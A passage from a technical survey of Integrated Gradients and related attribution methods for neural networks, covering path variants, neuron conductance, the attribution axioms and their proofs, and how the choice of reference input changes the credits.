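| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG was also best in a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels from small images and then retrained the network. But Blur IG beat it with ResNet18 on both pet and flower photographs. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG came close to Integrated Gradients only when the patterns entered at almost the same time, which makes the path nearly straight.

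Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but change how each step's credit is divided. If the output changes by δf during a step, their method, ERIG, gives input i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

of that change, where gᵢ is the slope for input i and τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The shares add up to 1, so the total is exact with any number of steps. But no share is ever zero. For a model whose output is simply x₁, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with their usual setting of τ = 3 gives x₁ a credit of 0.58 and x₂ a credit of 0.42, although x₂ has no effect at all.

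ERIG's main advantage is that its maps change much less when someone adds slight noise to the image. On one network, the largest change was about 8,000 times smaller than with Integrated Gradients. Part of this difference comes from scale, because ERIG spreads credit thinly over many pixels. Relative to the size of the map's values, the change was about 28 times smaller. A stable map also isn't necessarily informative, since one that gave every pixel the same share would hardly change either. In tests of pixel rankings, ERIG did about as well as the best existing method.

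Changing how the gradients are weighted can undo some of the benefit of integrating. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the attributions over references drawn from the straight line. With uniform sampling, this is the same as multiplying each gradient by α, so gradients near the input count most. This cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third, but also cuts the credit in the saturation example from 1 to ¼, because the output rises only in the first half of the line, where the weights are smallest.

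### Conductance and hidden units

Integrated Gradients can also show which hidden units contributed to an output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a unit as the credit that flows through it on the way from the inputs to the output. For a unit with activation y,

Condʸ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

where the program computes both slopes at the blend x′ + α(x − x′). The product of the two slopes is the part of input i's influence that passes through y. Adding these parts over all the units in a layer gives the full slope ∂F/∂xᵢ, so the conductances in each layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

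An earlier measure, internal influence, averages ∂F/∂y along the path but leaves out how much y changes. This can give the wrong sign. Suppose y = −x and the output equals y. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of y is −1, which matches this change, but its internal influence is +1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at different positions. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the score the method had given that filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.92 for gradient × activation. They caution that this test favours gradient × activation, because removing a single filter is much like measuring a slope. In a second test, they used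 each method to choose five filters and trained a simple classifier on those alone. The average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient × activation.

They could use only 100 images because their program for computing conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed this obstacle by rearranging the formula. The sum Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes along the path, dy/dα, so

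Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

This applies the general path formula to a hidden layer, where the path consists of the activations the network produces as the input moves along its straight line. At each step, a program therefore needs only the gradient at the layer and the change in each activation. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* later used this version to find important neurons in a model that ranks search results.

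The 2018 study also compared the method with DeepLIFT on the MNIST network from the original DeepLIFT experiments. In each of two layers, the researchers took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their reference values and reset them all to those values. They then compared the change in the winning class's score with the change the attributions predicted.

| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time (seconds) |
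|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

DeepLIFT with both rules was the most accurate, with 43% less error than conductance in the second layer. It was also far faster, although better batching would narrow the gap. As in those experiments, a single gradient did as well as integration, so the test is weak evidence about networks in which saturation matters. The researchers note that conductance still has a theoretical advantage, because DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

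### Attribution from one layer to the next

To understand how a network computes its output, researchers may want to know how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in its post *Interpretability* for using Integrated Gradients to measure this. The input is the activations of one layer, and the output is one activation in the next layer. The path is a straight line from the reference activations to the actual ones.

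Apollo chooses a straight line because it wants attributions to make sense whichever axes the researcher uses to describe a layer's activations. The activations define a point in space, and rotating the axes gives the same point different coordinates. Pixels have an obvious set of axes, but Apollo argues that hidden layers do not. Suppose one axis points from the reference to the actual activations. Only the coordinate along this axis has changed, so it should get all the credit. A straight path moves along this axis alone. A bent path also moves out along another axis and back, and if the slope differs between the two legs, that axis gets credit even though its coordinate is the same at the start and end. The claim that hidden layers have no obvious axes is weaker for a layer that feeds into ReLUs, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and so singles out one set of axes.

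Conductance fails Apollo's requirement because its path through a hidden layer usually bends. For example, suppose two hidden units compute x and x², the output is their product, and x rises from 0 to 1. Integrating along a straight line between the starting and final activations attributes ½ to each unit. Conductance attributes ⅓ to the first and ⅔ to the second, because x² rises mostly towards the end, when x is already large. However, conductance uses only activations that the network produces for some blend of input and reference, while the straight line passes through (½, ½), which no value of x produces.

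Apollo has no principled way to choose the reference. It could be zero or the average activation over a dataset, but one layer's average activation does not generally produce the next layer's average, so attributions that use averages as the reference do not add up consistently across layers. Apollo also loses completeness when it combines attributions for many inputs, because it takes the square root of the average squared attribution.

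In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether it would take less compute to remove a feature and measure the effect. It would for a single pair of features, since that takes one run of the network. For all pairs between two layers with d features each, removal takes about d² runs, while Integrated Gradients takes about d times the number of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, removal takes about a million runs and Integrated Gradients about 50,000 forward and backward passes each. Another objection was that completeness is not worth having and that no sensible method can provide it. The reply was that scores without a limit of this kind on their total hardly count as attributions.

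## What the axioms guarantee

Nobody has a list of correct credits for a real network's prediction, so an attribution can't be checked against one. Tests that change the highest-scoring pixels are one substitute, but Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted them. A surprising result could come from the unnatural images, the network or the attribution method, and they found no test that could separate these causes. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sensible method should have and that one can check by proof.

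Write aᵢ(F) for the credit that a method gives input i for the output of F at x, relative to the reference x′. The axioms are:

- Sensitivity (a): if only one input changed and the output changed too, that input gets some credit. If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ(F) ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: an input that never affects the output gets no credit. If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then aᵢ(F) = 0.
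- Implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then aᵢ(F) = aᵢ(G) for every i.
- Linearity: attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their attributions. For any numbers b and c, aᵢ(bF + cG) = b·aᵢ(F) + c·aᵢ(G).
- Completeness: the credits add up to the change in output. That is, a₁(F) + … + aₙ(F) = F(x) − F(x′).
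- Symmetry: interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal credit. If swapping inputs i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then aᵢ(F) = aⱼ(F).

Completeness matters most when people use the model's output as a number, as when a model sets insurance premiums. Implementation invariance matters because training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and the explanation should be the same whichever weights result.

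| Axiom | Gradient | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes, if the network itself adds the two outputs | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | Yes |

Gradient × input satisfies and fails the same axioms as the gradient. Both fail sensitivity (a) when the output saturates. DeepLIFT's three failures have a single cause, which a small example shows.

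### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

F subtracts 1 after the ReLU on x₁, and G subtracts it before. The order matters only when x₁ is below 1, and then the outer ReLU turns the result into 0 in both networks. F and G therefore always have the same output. With the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), it rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule divides this rise as follows:

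| Step | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the ReLU on x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum inside the outer ReLU | from −1 to 1 | from 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Credit for x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Credit for x₂ | 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

Both columns add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal a problem. Integrated Gradients follows the points (3α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until α = ½, and after that its slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The average slopes along the path are therefore ½ and −½. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs, 3 and 1, gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

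The chain rule holds for ordinary slopes, which is why gradients do not depend on the implementation. It also holds for finite differences when each unit has a single input, because the Δh cancels in (Δy/Δh) × (Δh/Δx). The 2017 paper presents an inequality meant to show the chain rule failing, but the inequality describes a chain of single-input units, so its two sides are equal. The rule fails when a unit has several inputs. In G, the sum inside the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −⅓ while x₂ rises and x₁ is still below 1, and then climbs to 1, so the outer ReLU is active only in the second half of the path. DeepLIFT compares the endpoints, 0 and 1, and assigns a multiplier of 1, as if the ReLU had been active throughout. It then multiplies this by the ⅔ from the ReLU on x₁. The two ReLUs are active together for half of the path, so the correct average slope is ½.

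The same pair explains DeepLIFT's other failures. A network that computes F − G always outputs 0, so neither input has any effect, but DeepLIFT attributes −0.5 and 0.5 to them, which violates sensitivity (b). It also violates symmetry. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in F(x₁, x₃) + G(x₂, x₃) never changes the output, yet at (3, 3, 1) DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 to x₁ and 2 to x₂.

Switching to RevealCancel solves the problem for this pair, giving attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it doesn't solve it in general. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₃)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₃)) also compute the same function, but at (3, 1, 1) RevealCancel gives x₁ a credit of 2 in the first and 1.875 in the second.

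Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation also gives F and G different attributions, but this depends on how it treats biases. If it distributes relevance only to the inputs, the attributions match DeepLIFT's. If the biases also receive a share, both networks get (3, −1), the same as with gradient × input. Guided backpropagation violates sensitivity (a). With x₁ fixed at 3, F falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, but guided backpropagation always attributes 0 to x₂ because it discards the negative signal that reaches the ReLU on x₂.

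### A theory borrowed from economics

Most of these axioms come from the study of cost sharing. Suppose two towns use x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 units of water from a shared plant whose total cost is the cube of the total demand, (x₁ + x₂)³ = 4³ = 64. A cost-sharing method determines how much of the 64 each town should pay.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974) gives one answer, in which each town pays, for each unit it demands, the average cost of an additional unit as both demands rise in proportion from zero to their full levels. At a fraction α of full demand, an additional unit costs 3(4α)² = 48α², which averages 16 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the towns pay 16 and 48. This rule has the same formula as Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero.

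Eric Friedman's *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004) describes all the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). They are the path methods and averages of path methods, where each path is monotone, meaning that no input moves back towards its starting value. The Shapley value is one such average, with one path for each order in which the inputs can be switched from their starting values to their final ones.

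Sundararajan and colleagues used this theorem to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They added their own theorem that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Together, the two claims seemed to single out Integrated Gradients. But they acknowledged that the Shapley value also satisfies every axiom if averages of paths are allowed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) likewise notes that such averages can preserve symmetry. For the minimum of two inputs, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller one, while the Shapley value splits it. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for either result somewhat subjective. Their main objection to the Shapley value was the amount of computation it requires.

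### The gaps in the 2017 claims

Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost never falls when a demand rises and that no one receives a negative bill. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is therefore false, at least if "path methods" means monotone paths and their averages, as in Friedman's theorem.

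Their counterexample is the product x₁x₂, with reference (0, 0), input (1, 0) and a path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raising x₂ first changes nothing. Raising x₁ then lifts the output from 0 to 1, so x₁ gets a credit of 1. Lowering x₂ brings the output back to 0, so x₂ gets −1. No monotone path, or average of monotone paths, can give a negative credit here, because the product never falls when either input rises. Yet the detour satisfies all four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same mistake in two uniqueness claims from 2020. They left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of paths if non-monotone paths are allowed.

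Paths with detours also disprove a smaller claim in the 2017 paper, that completeness implies sensitivity (a). For x₁(1 − x₂) on the same path, only x₁ differs between the reference and the input, and the output rises from 0 to 1. But the whole rise happens on the last leg, when x₂ returns to 0, so x₁ gets 0 credit and x₂ gets 1. These credits satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity (a). Completeness implies sensitivity (a) only for methods that give no credit to unchanged inputs, as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do.

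The symmetry theorem has a different gap, which Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, identified. Symmetry restricts a method only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values in both the input and the reference. In that case the two must move together along a monotone path. When their values differ, the axiom requires nothing, and the path may bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple path of this sort for inputs between 0 and 1:

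γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If two inputs have the same starting value and the same final value, their exponents are equal and they move together, so the method preserves symmetry. For the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, ½), the output rises to ½ along the path (t, ½·t^¼), and most of the rise in x₂ comes early. This path credits x₁ with 0.4 and x₂ with 0.1, while Integrated Gradients gives each 0.25. Lerma and Lucas object to the proof, but they regard such paths as artificial and see no reason to prefer them to a straight line.

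Paths that depend on the model can also preserve symmetry. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove this for Guided IG. Two interchangeable inputs with equal values have equal slopes, so a rule that moves the inputs with the smallest slopes moves both at once. Sarpong and Commey state that the method loses symmetry, but the Guided IG proof seems sound as long as the program treats ties equally. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues that its curved paths preserve symmetry too, though it also repeats the 2017 theorem for paths that must work for every function.

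Even completeness requires more than the two conditions in the 2017 proof, continuity and a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point, so adding up the slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected version requires that the output change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that the gradient exist at almost every point of the path itself.

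Common networks satisfy the condition on speed, but the path can run along a kink. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two pixels, both pixels are equally bright, and the reference is black. The pixels stay equal along the whole straight line, and the maximum has no gradient where its two inputs are equal. A program still returns an answer, but that answer depends on how it computes the maximum. With the usual slope of 0 at the kink, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives all the credit to x₂, while x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives it all to x₁. In this case Integrated Gradients, as implemented, violates both symmetry and implementation invariance.

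### Four characterisations that hold

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about path methods by adding one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input gets negative credit if moving any input from its reference value towards its actual value never lowers the output. This rules out the detour. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

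A smooth function on a bounded range has bounded slopes, so the proof can add a steep enough weighted sum of the inputs to make a function that never decreases as any input increases. Friedman's theorem applies to this new function. Completeness and sensitivity (b) already fix the attributions of the weighted sum, so by linearity, subtracting them gives the attributions of the original function.

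Averages of monotone paths still include the Shapley value and many other methods. To single out Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four separate results, each with its own assumptions:

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | The method uses a single monotone path | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
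| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b); for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Credit in proportion to powers | Continuity under polynomial approximation | Smooth networks only |

"Smooth" here means that a power series describes the function around every point. For ReLU networks, the results cover only cases where Integrated Gradients is defined, which excludes the case of the two equally bright pixels.

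Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, for example when an engineer converts a model to accept a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. In symbols, a(x, x′, F) = a(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹), where T rescales and shifts one input. A path method that satisfies this axiom must use stretched copies of a single path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All the inputs have equal values at both ends of that path, so symmetry requires it to be straight. The bent path above violates affine scale invariance because its exponents change with the units.

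Proportionality requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. The two towns meet this requirement when both pay 16 per unit. Under the Shapley value, they pay 19 and 45, or 19 and 15 per unit, which violates the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more natural for money than for machine learning. A sum of investments has a clear meaning, unlike the sum of a patient's age and blood pressure.

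Symmetric monotonicity, which Peyton Young used in 1985 to characterise the Aumann–Shapley method, compares credit per unit of change. If the slope of F with respect to input i is never greater than the slope of G with respect to input j, then

aᵢ(F) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ aⱼ(G) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

and unchanged inputs get nothing. The towns illustrate this axiom too. An additional unit always costs the same whichever town uses it, so both must pay the same price per unit.

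The result about powers starts from simple products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With reference (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each input half of this total, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, in proportion to the number of times each input appears in the product. It is the only method that divides all such products this way and whose attributions for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations of a function approach its attributions for the function itself. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a weaker result. As smooth replacements for the ReLUs become sharper, the Integrated Gradients attributions approach those of the original network, provided that the straight line from reference to input does not run along a kink.

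### What the axioms leave open

None of the axioms determines which reference to use. Integrated Gradients satisfies them with a black image, a white image or random noise, although the credits can differ greatly. For the function that F and G share, the credit for x₂ at (3, 1) is −0.5 with reference (0, 0), −1 with (3, 0) and 0 with (0, 1).

Even with the reference fixed, the axioms leave a choice of method, and rival methods have their own uniqueness claims. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, state that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetry, linearity and continuity, where continuity means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions. This cannot be right for smooth networks, because Integrated Gradients also satisfies all five axioms on smooth functions and can give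 different attributions. For x₁²x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Shapley value gives (½, ½) and Integrated Gradients gives (⅔, ⅓).

Continuity favours the Shapley value when the function has kinks. For max(x, y) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1), so changing each input by 0.01 moves all the credit from one to the other. The Shapley values barely change, from (0.5, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.5). This is a reason to prefer Shapley values for someone who wants stable explanations of a ReLU network, but someone who cares about proportional credit still has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients.

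Giving up an axiom can also be reasonable. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a user-supplied graph of how the inputs affect one another. It gives up sensitivity (b) but keeps the other five axioms under additional conditions on the graph. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores education. Sensitivity (b) requires zero credit for education. But if education raises income, someone asking why an applicant got the loan may want education to receive some credit, while someone checking which inputs the model uses will not.

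Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who did the most to establish the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients rigorously, think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best. They suggest using the less common axioms, such as proportionality, to decide whether Integrated Gradients suits a given application.

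## Choosing the reference

The axioms leave the choice of reference open, and a linear model shows how much depends on it, because Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all agree there. Each of them gives input i its weight times its difference-from-reference, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Suppose that a model estimates the price of a flat, in thousands of dollars, as

price = 3 × area + 40 × rooms

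with the area in square metres. For a flat of 70 square metres with 4 rooms, the estimate is 370. The average flat in the data has 80 square metres and 3 rooms, and its estimate is 360.

| Reference | Credit for area | Credit for rooms | Total | Output minus reference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 210 | 160 | 370 | 370 − 0 = 370 |
| Average flat | −30 | 40 | 10 | 370 − 360 = 10 |

Switching the reference from zeros to the average flat makes both credits smaller, turns the credit for area negative and moves rooms from second place to first. Both rows satisfy completeness. The first row breaks down the full price of 370, while the second breaks down the difference of 10 from the average price. The flat costs 10 more than average because the additional room adds 40 and the smaller area takes away 30.

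The switch lowers the credit for area by 240 and the credit for rooms by 120 for every flat. Across many flats, the credits for area therefore keep the same order and spacing, but the ranking of the two inputs within one flat can change. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found a similar pattern in trained networks. They generated data from the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples and computed attributions for 1,000 others. X₂ varied around a mean of 2. An example with X₂ = 2 should get a credit of 2 for that input if the reference is zero, and no credit if the reference is the mean of each input. The Integrated Gradients scores shifted downwards as expected.

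Koenen and Wright conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found between attribution methods. In their simulations, scores from different methods usually rose and fell together across examples, even when the methods ranked the inputs of a single example differently. The simulations had no interactions or correlations between inputs, so the methods may disagree for other reasons on real data.

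Rescaling the data can also change the reference without anyone noticing. Engineers often subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training, which makes a reference of zero equal to the data mean. Koenen and Wright ran a simulation with 12 inputs 200 times under different kinds of scaling. When they left the inputs unscaled or only divided them by their largest value, zero-reference scores followed the true effects less closely, especially for nonlinear effects. Using the means as the reference corrected this.

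### The original advice

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score close to zero. Then F(x) − F(x′) nearly equals F(x), so the user can read the credits as shares of the output itself, as in the first row of the table.

Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to have no signal at all, as well as a low score, so that anything visible in the attributions comes from the input. A low score alone doesn't ensure this. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" becomes zero. If this adversarial image were the reference for a photograph of an elephant, the difference between the two images would include the outline of the microscope, and the attributions might show it. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image or random noise, and note that the attributions may show edges more cleanly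 with black.

Choosing a reference is harder for text because no word represents the absence of input. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a reference in which all these numbers are zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an embedding of all zeros can represent a completely unimportant word.

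Shrikumar and colleagues suggest a more general approach, asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The answer depends on knowledge of the subject. For handwritten digits, they use a reference of all zeros because the images have a black background. They leave open how to compute a good reference from data.

Their question also applies when no input value represents absence. A weather model, for example, always receives some temperature and pressure. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests several references for such models, including the average conditions for the time of year, another forecast, and another run from the same set of forecasts. Each reference leads to a different explanation, so stating the reference lets readers know which explanation they are reading.

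In medicine, the natural comparison is often with a healthy patient. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains predictions about microscope slides of tissue, which the model receives as embeddings of many small patches. For a slide with a tumour, the method draws its reference patches from slides without one. The paper's objections to other references are that a zero embedding may carry an unintended meaning, the dataset mean tends to resemble the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

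### How the usual references fail

An input that equals its reference gets no credit, so attributions can miss very important inputs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level and the reference were both 0, blood sugar would get no credit for the prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal.

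They show the same problem in an ImageNet classifier. With a black reference, the attributions for a killer whale leave out the black parts of the whale. Changing the reference to another colour only makes the method blind to that colour instead. They examine four alternatives:

- The maximum-distance image sets each pixel to the allowed value furthest from its actual one. Every pixel then differs from the reference, but the reference contains a great deal of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent absence.
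- A blurred copy removes fine detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so they tend to get little credit, and the attributions favour edges and texture.
- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value. Some pixels land close to their actual values by chance and lose their credit, which leaves random gaps in the map.
- Gaussian noise centred on the image has the same problem. If the noise is weak, the object also remains recognisable in the reference.

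Averaging the attributions over many random references fills in the gaps but takes more computation. Noise can also match the data more closely. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings of brain activity. This noise lacks the recordings' patterns over time, whereas a reference of zero represents no signal at all.

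The data mean avoids extreme values, but it may not match any real input. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, X₄ was always 0 or 1 and had a mean of 0.4. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that in high-dimensional data the mean is often a state that never occurs. Its test case is the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles around two lobes. With the mean as the reference, all three variables got little credit near the centre, as expected for inputs close to the reference. For hidden units, a running mean of past activations can serve as the reference, and some methods use it to decide which units to keep.

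There are two good references for DNA, and Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with both. A network usually receives each position as four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The first reference replaces these numbers at every position with the background frequencies of A, C, G and T, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in their simulation, so it doesn't correspond to any real DNA sequence.

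The second reference is the same sequence with its letters shuffled. The result is a possible sequence, and shuffling breaks up most motifs. But shuffling keeps the number of each letter, so the attributions cannot show that a network relies on a sequence having many Gs and Cs. With the frequencies above, about 26% of positions keep their letter by chance and get no credit, which is one reason to average over several shuffles.

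### References outside the training data

Training determines how a network behaves on inputs like those in its data. Elsewhere its behaviour is largely an accident, yet Integrated Gradients gives the gradients there the same weight as all the others. Suppose that both inputs are always at least ½ in the training data, and compare these two networks:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(½ − x₁) + 2·ReLU(½ − x₂)

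The networks F and G agree on every input in the training data and at (0, 0), where both output 0. For the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives credits of (1, 1) for F and (2, 0) for G. The whole difference comes from the first half of the path, where there is no training data. With (½, ½) as the reference, both networks get (½, ½). Implementation invariance doesn't apply here, because F and G are different functions.

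Sarpong and Commey describe this problem for any straight path that starts from a zero reference outside the data. A realistic reference doesn't always solve it, since a blend of two photographs is rarely a realistic photograph. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the problem is serious in large language models. It compares a gradient-based attribution method with a version that averages gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to the actual text. The part of the path outside the training data distorted the scores, and the paper concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for these models. The comparison used only a zero reference, so it is weaker evidence about references the model has learned to interpret.

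### Can a test pick the best reference?

An attribution map can look right and be wrong, so looking at the maps is not a reliable way to test a reference. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of digits after making the brightness of the top left corner encode the correct answer. The network was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector produced maps that traced the digits but missed the corner, while attributions that used training images as references revealed it.

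Sturmfels and colleagues also compared references on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how quickly the score of the correct class fell. Uniform noise and references drawn from the training data beat most of the others, but the blurred reference did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. In another test, they replaced a box around the centre of the credited area, and all the references did about equally well, only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best reference.

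A test that removes pixels must replace them with something, so it needs a reference too. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ways of replacing pixels and found that the ranking of attribution methods depended strongly on the choice when the most important pixels were removed first. Even a linear model has this problem. Setting an input to zero changes the output by weight times value, which favours gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which favours the plain gradient.

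Picard and colleagues want a filling to remove information while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's scores fell, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the standard fillings did well on both. Networks also confidently predicted some class for most images that consisted only of filling. A black image can therefore have a near-zero score for "elephant" and a high score for another class.

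Realistic filling can put back the evidence that was removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the removed background, it will probably add more snow.

Picard and colleagues construct an empty image for each network. A program adjusts an image until all the activations entering the last layer are close to zero, so that only that layer's biases determine the scores. The program also matches the strength of coarse and fine patterns to their average in the dataset, which makes the image look more natural. These images gave a better compromise than the standard fillings. They differed greatly between networks, which suggests that no single image is empty for all of them. Picard and colleagues tested the images as fillings, not as references for Integrated Gradients.

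Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral reference as an input that the network cannot classify because it lies on the decision boundary, where the classes have equal scores. This definition agrees with the original advice to choose a reference with a near-zero score when there are 1,000 classes, since each has a probability of 0.001, but conflicts with it when there are only two, since each has a probability of 0.5.

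Their method finds points on the boundary and selects one for each input, so that the sign of a credit is meaningful. For example, a model might use the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease. A positive credit should mean that the difference in size from the reference pushes the prediction towards "healthy".

Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Many points also lie on the boundary, and they can give different credits. For example, suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, so its boundary is where x₁ + x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the references (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all lie on the boundary, but they give credits of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (½, ½), respectively. In image networks, the boundary is often so close to a photograph that the selected reference could be an adversarial image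 like the altered microscope.

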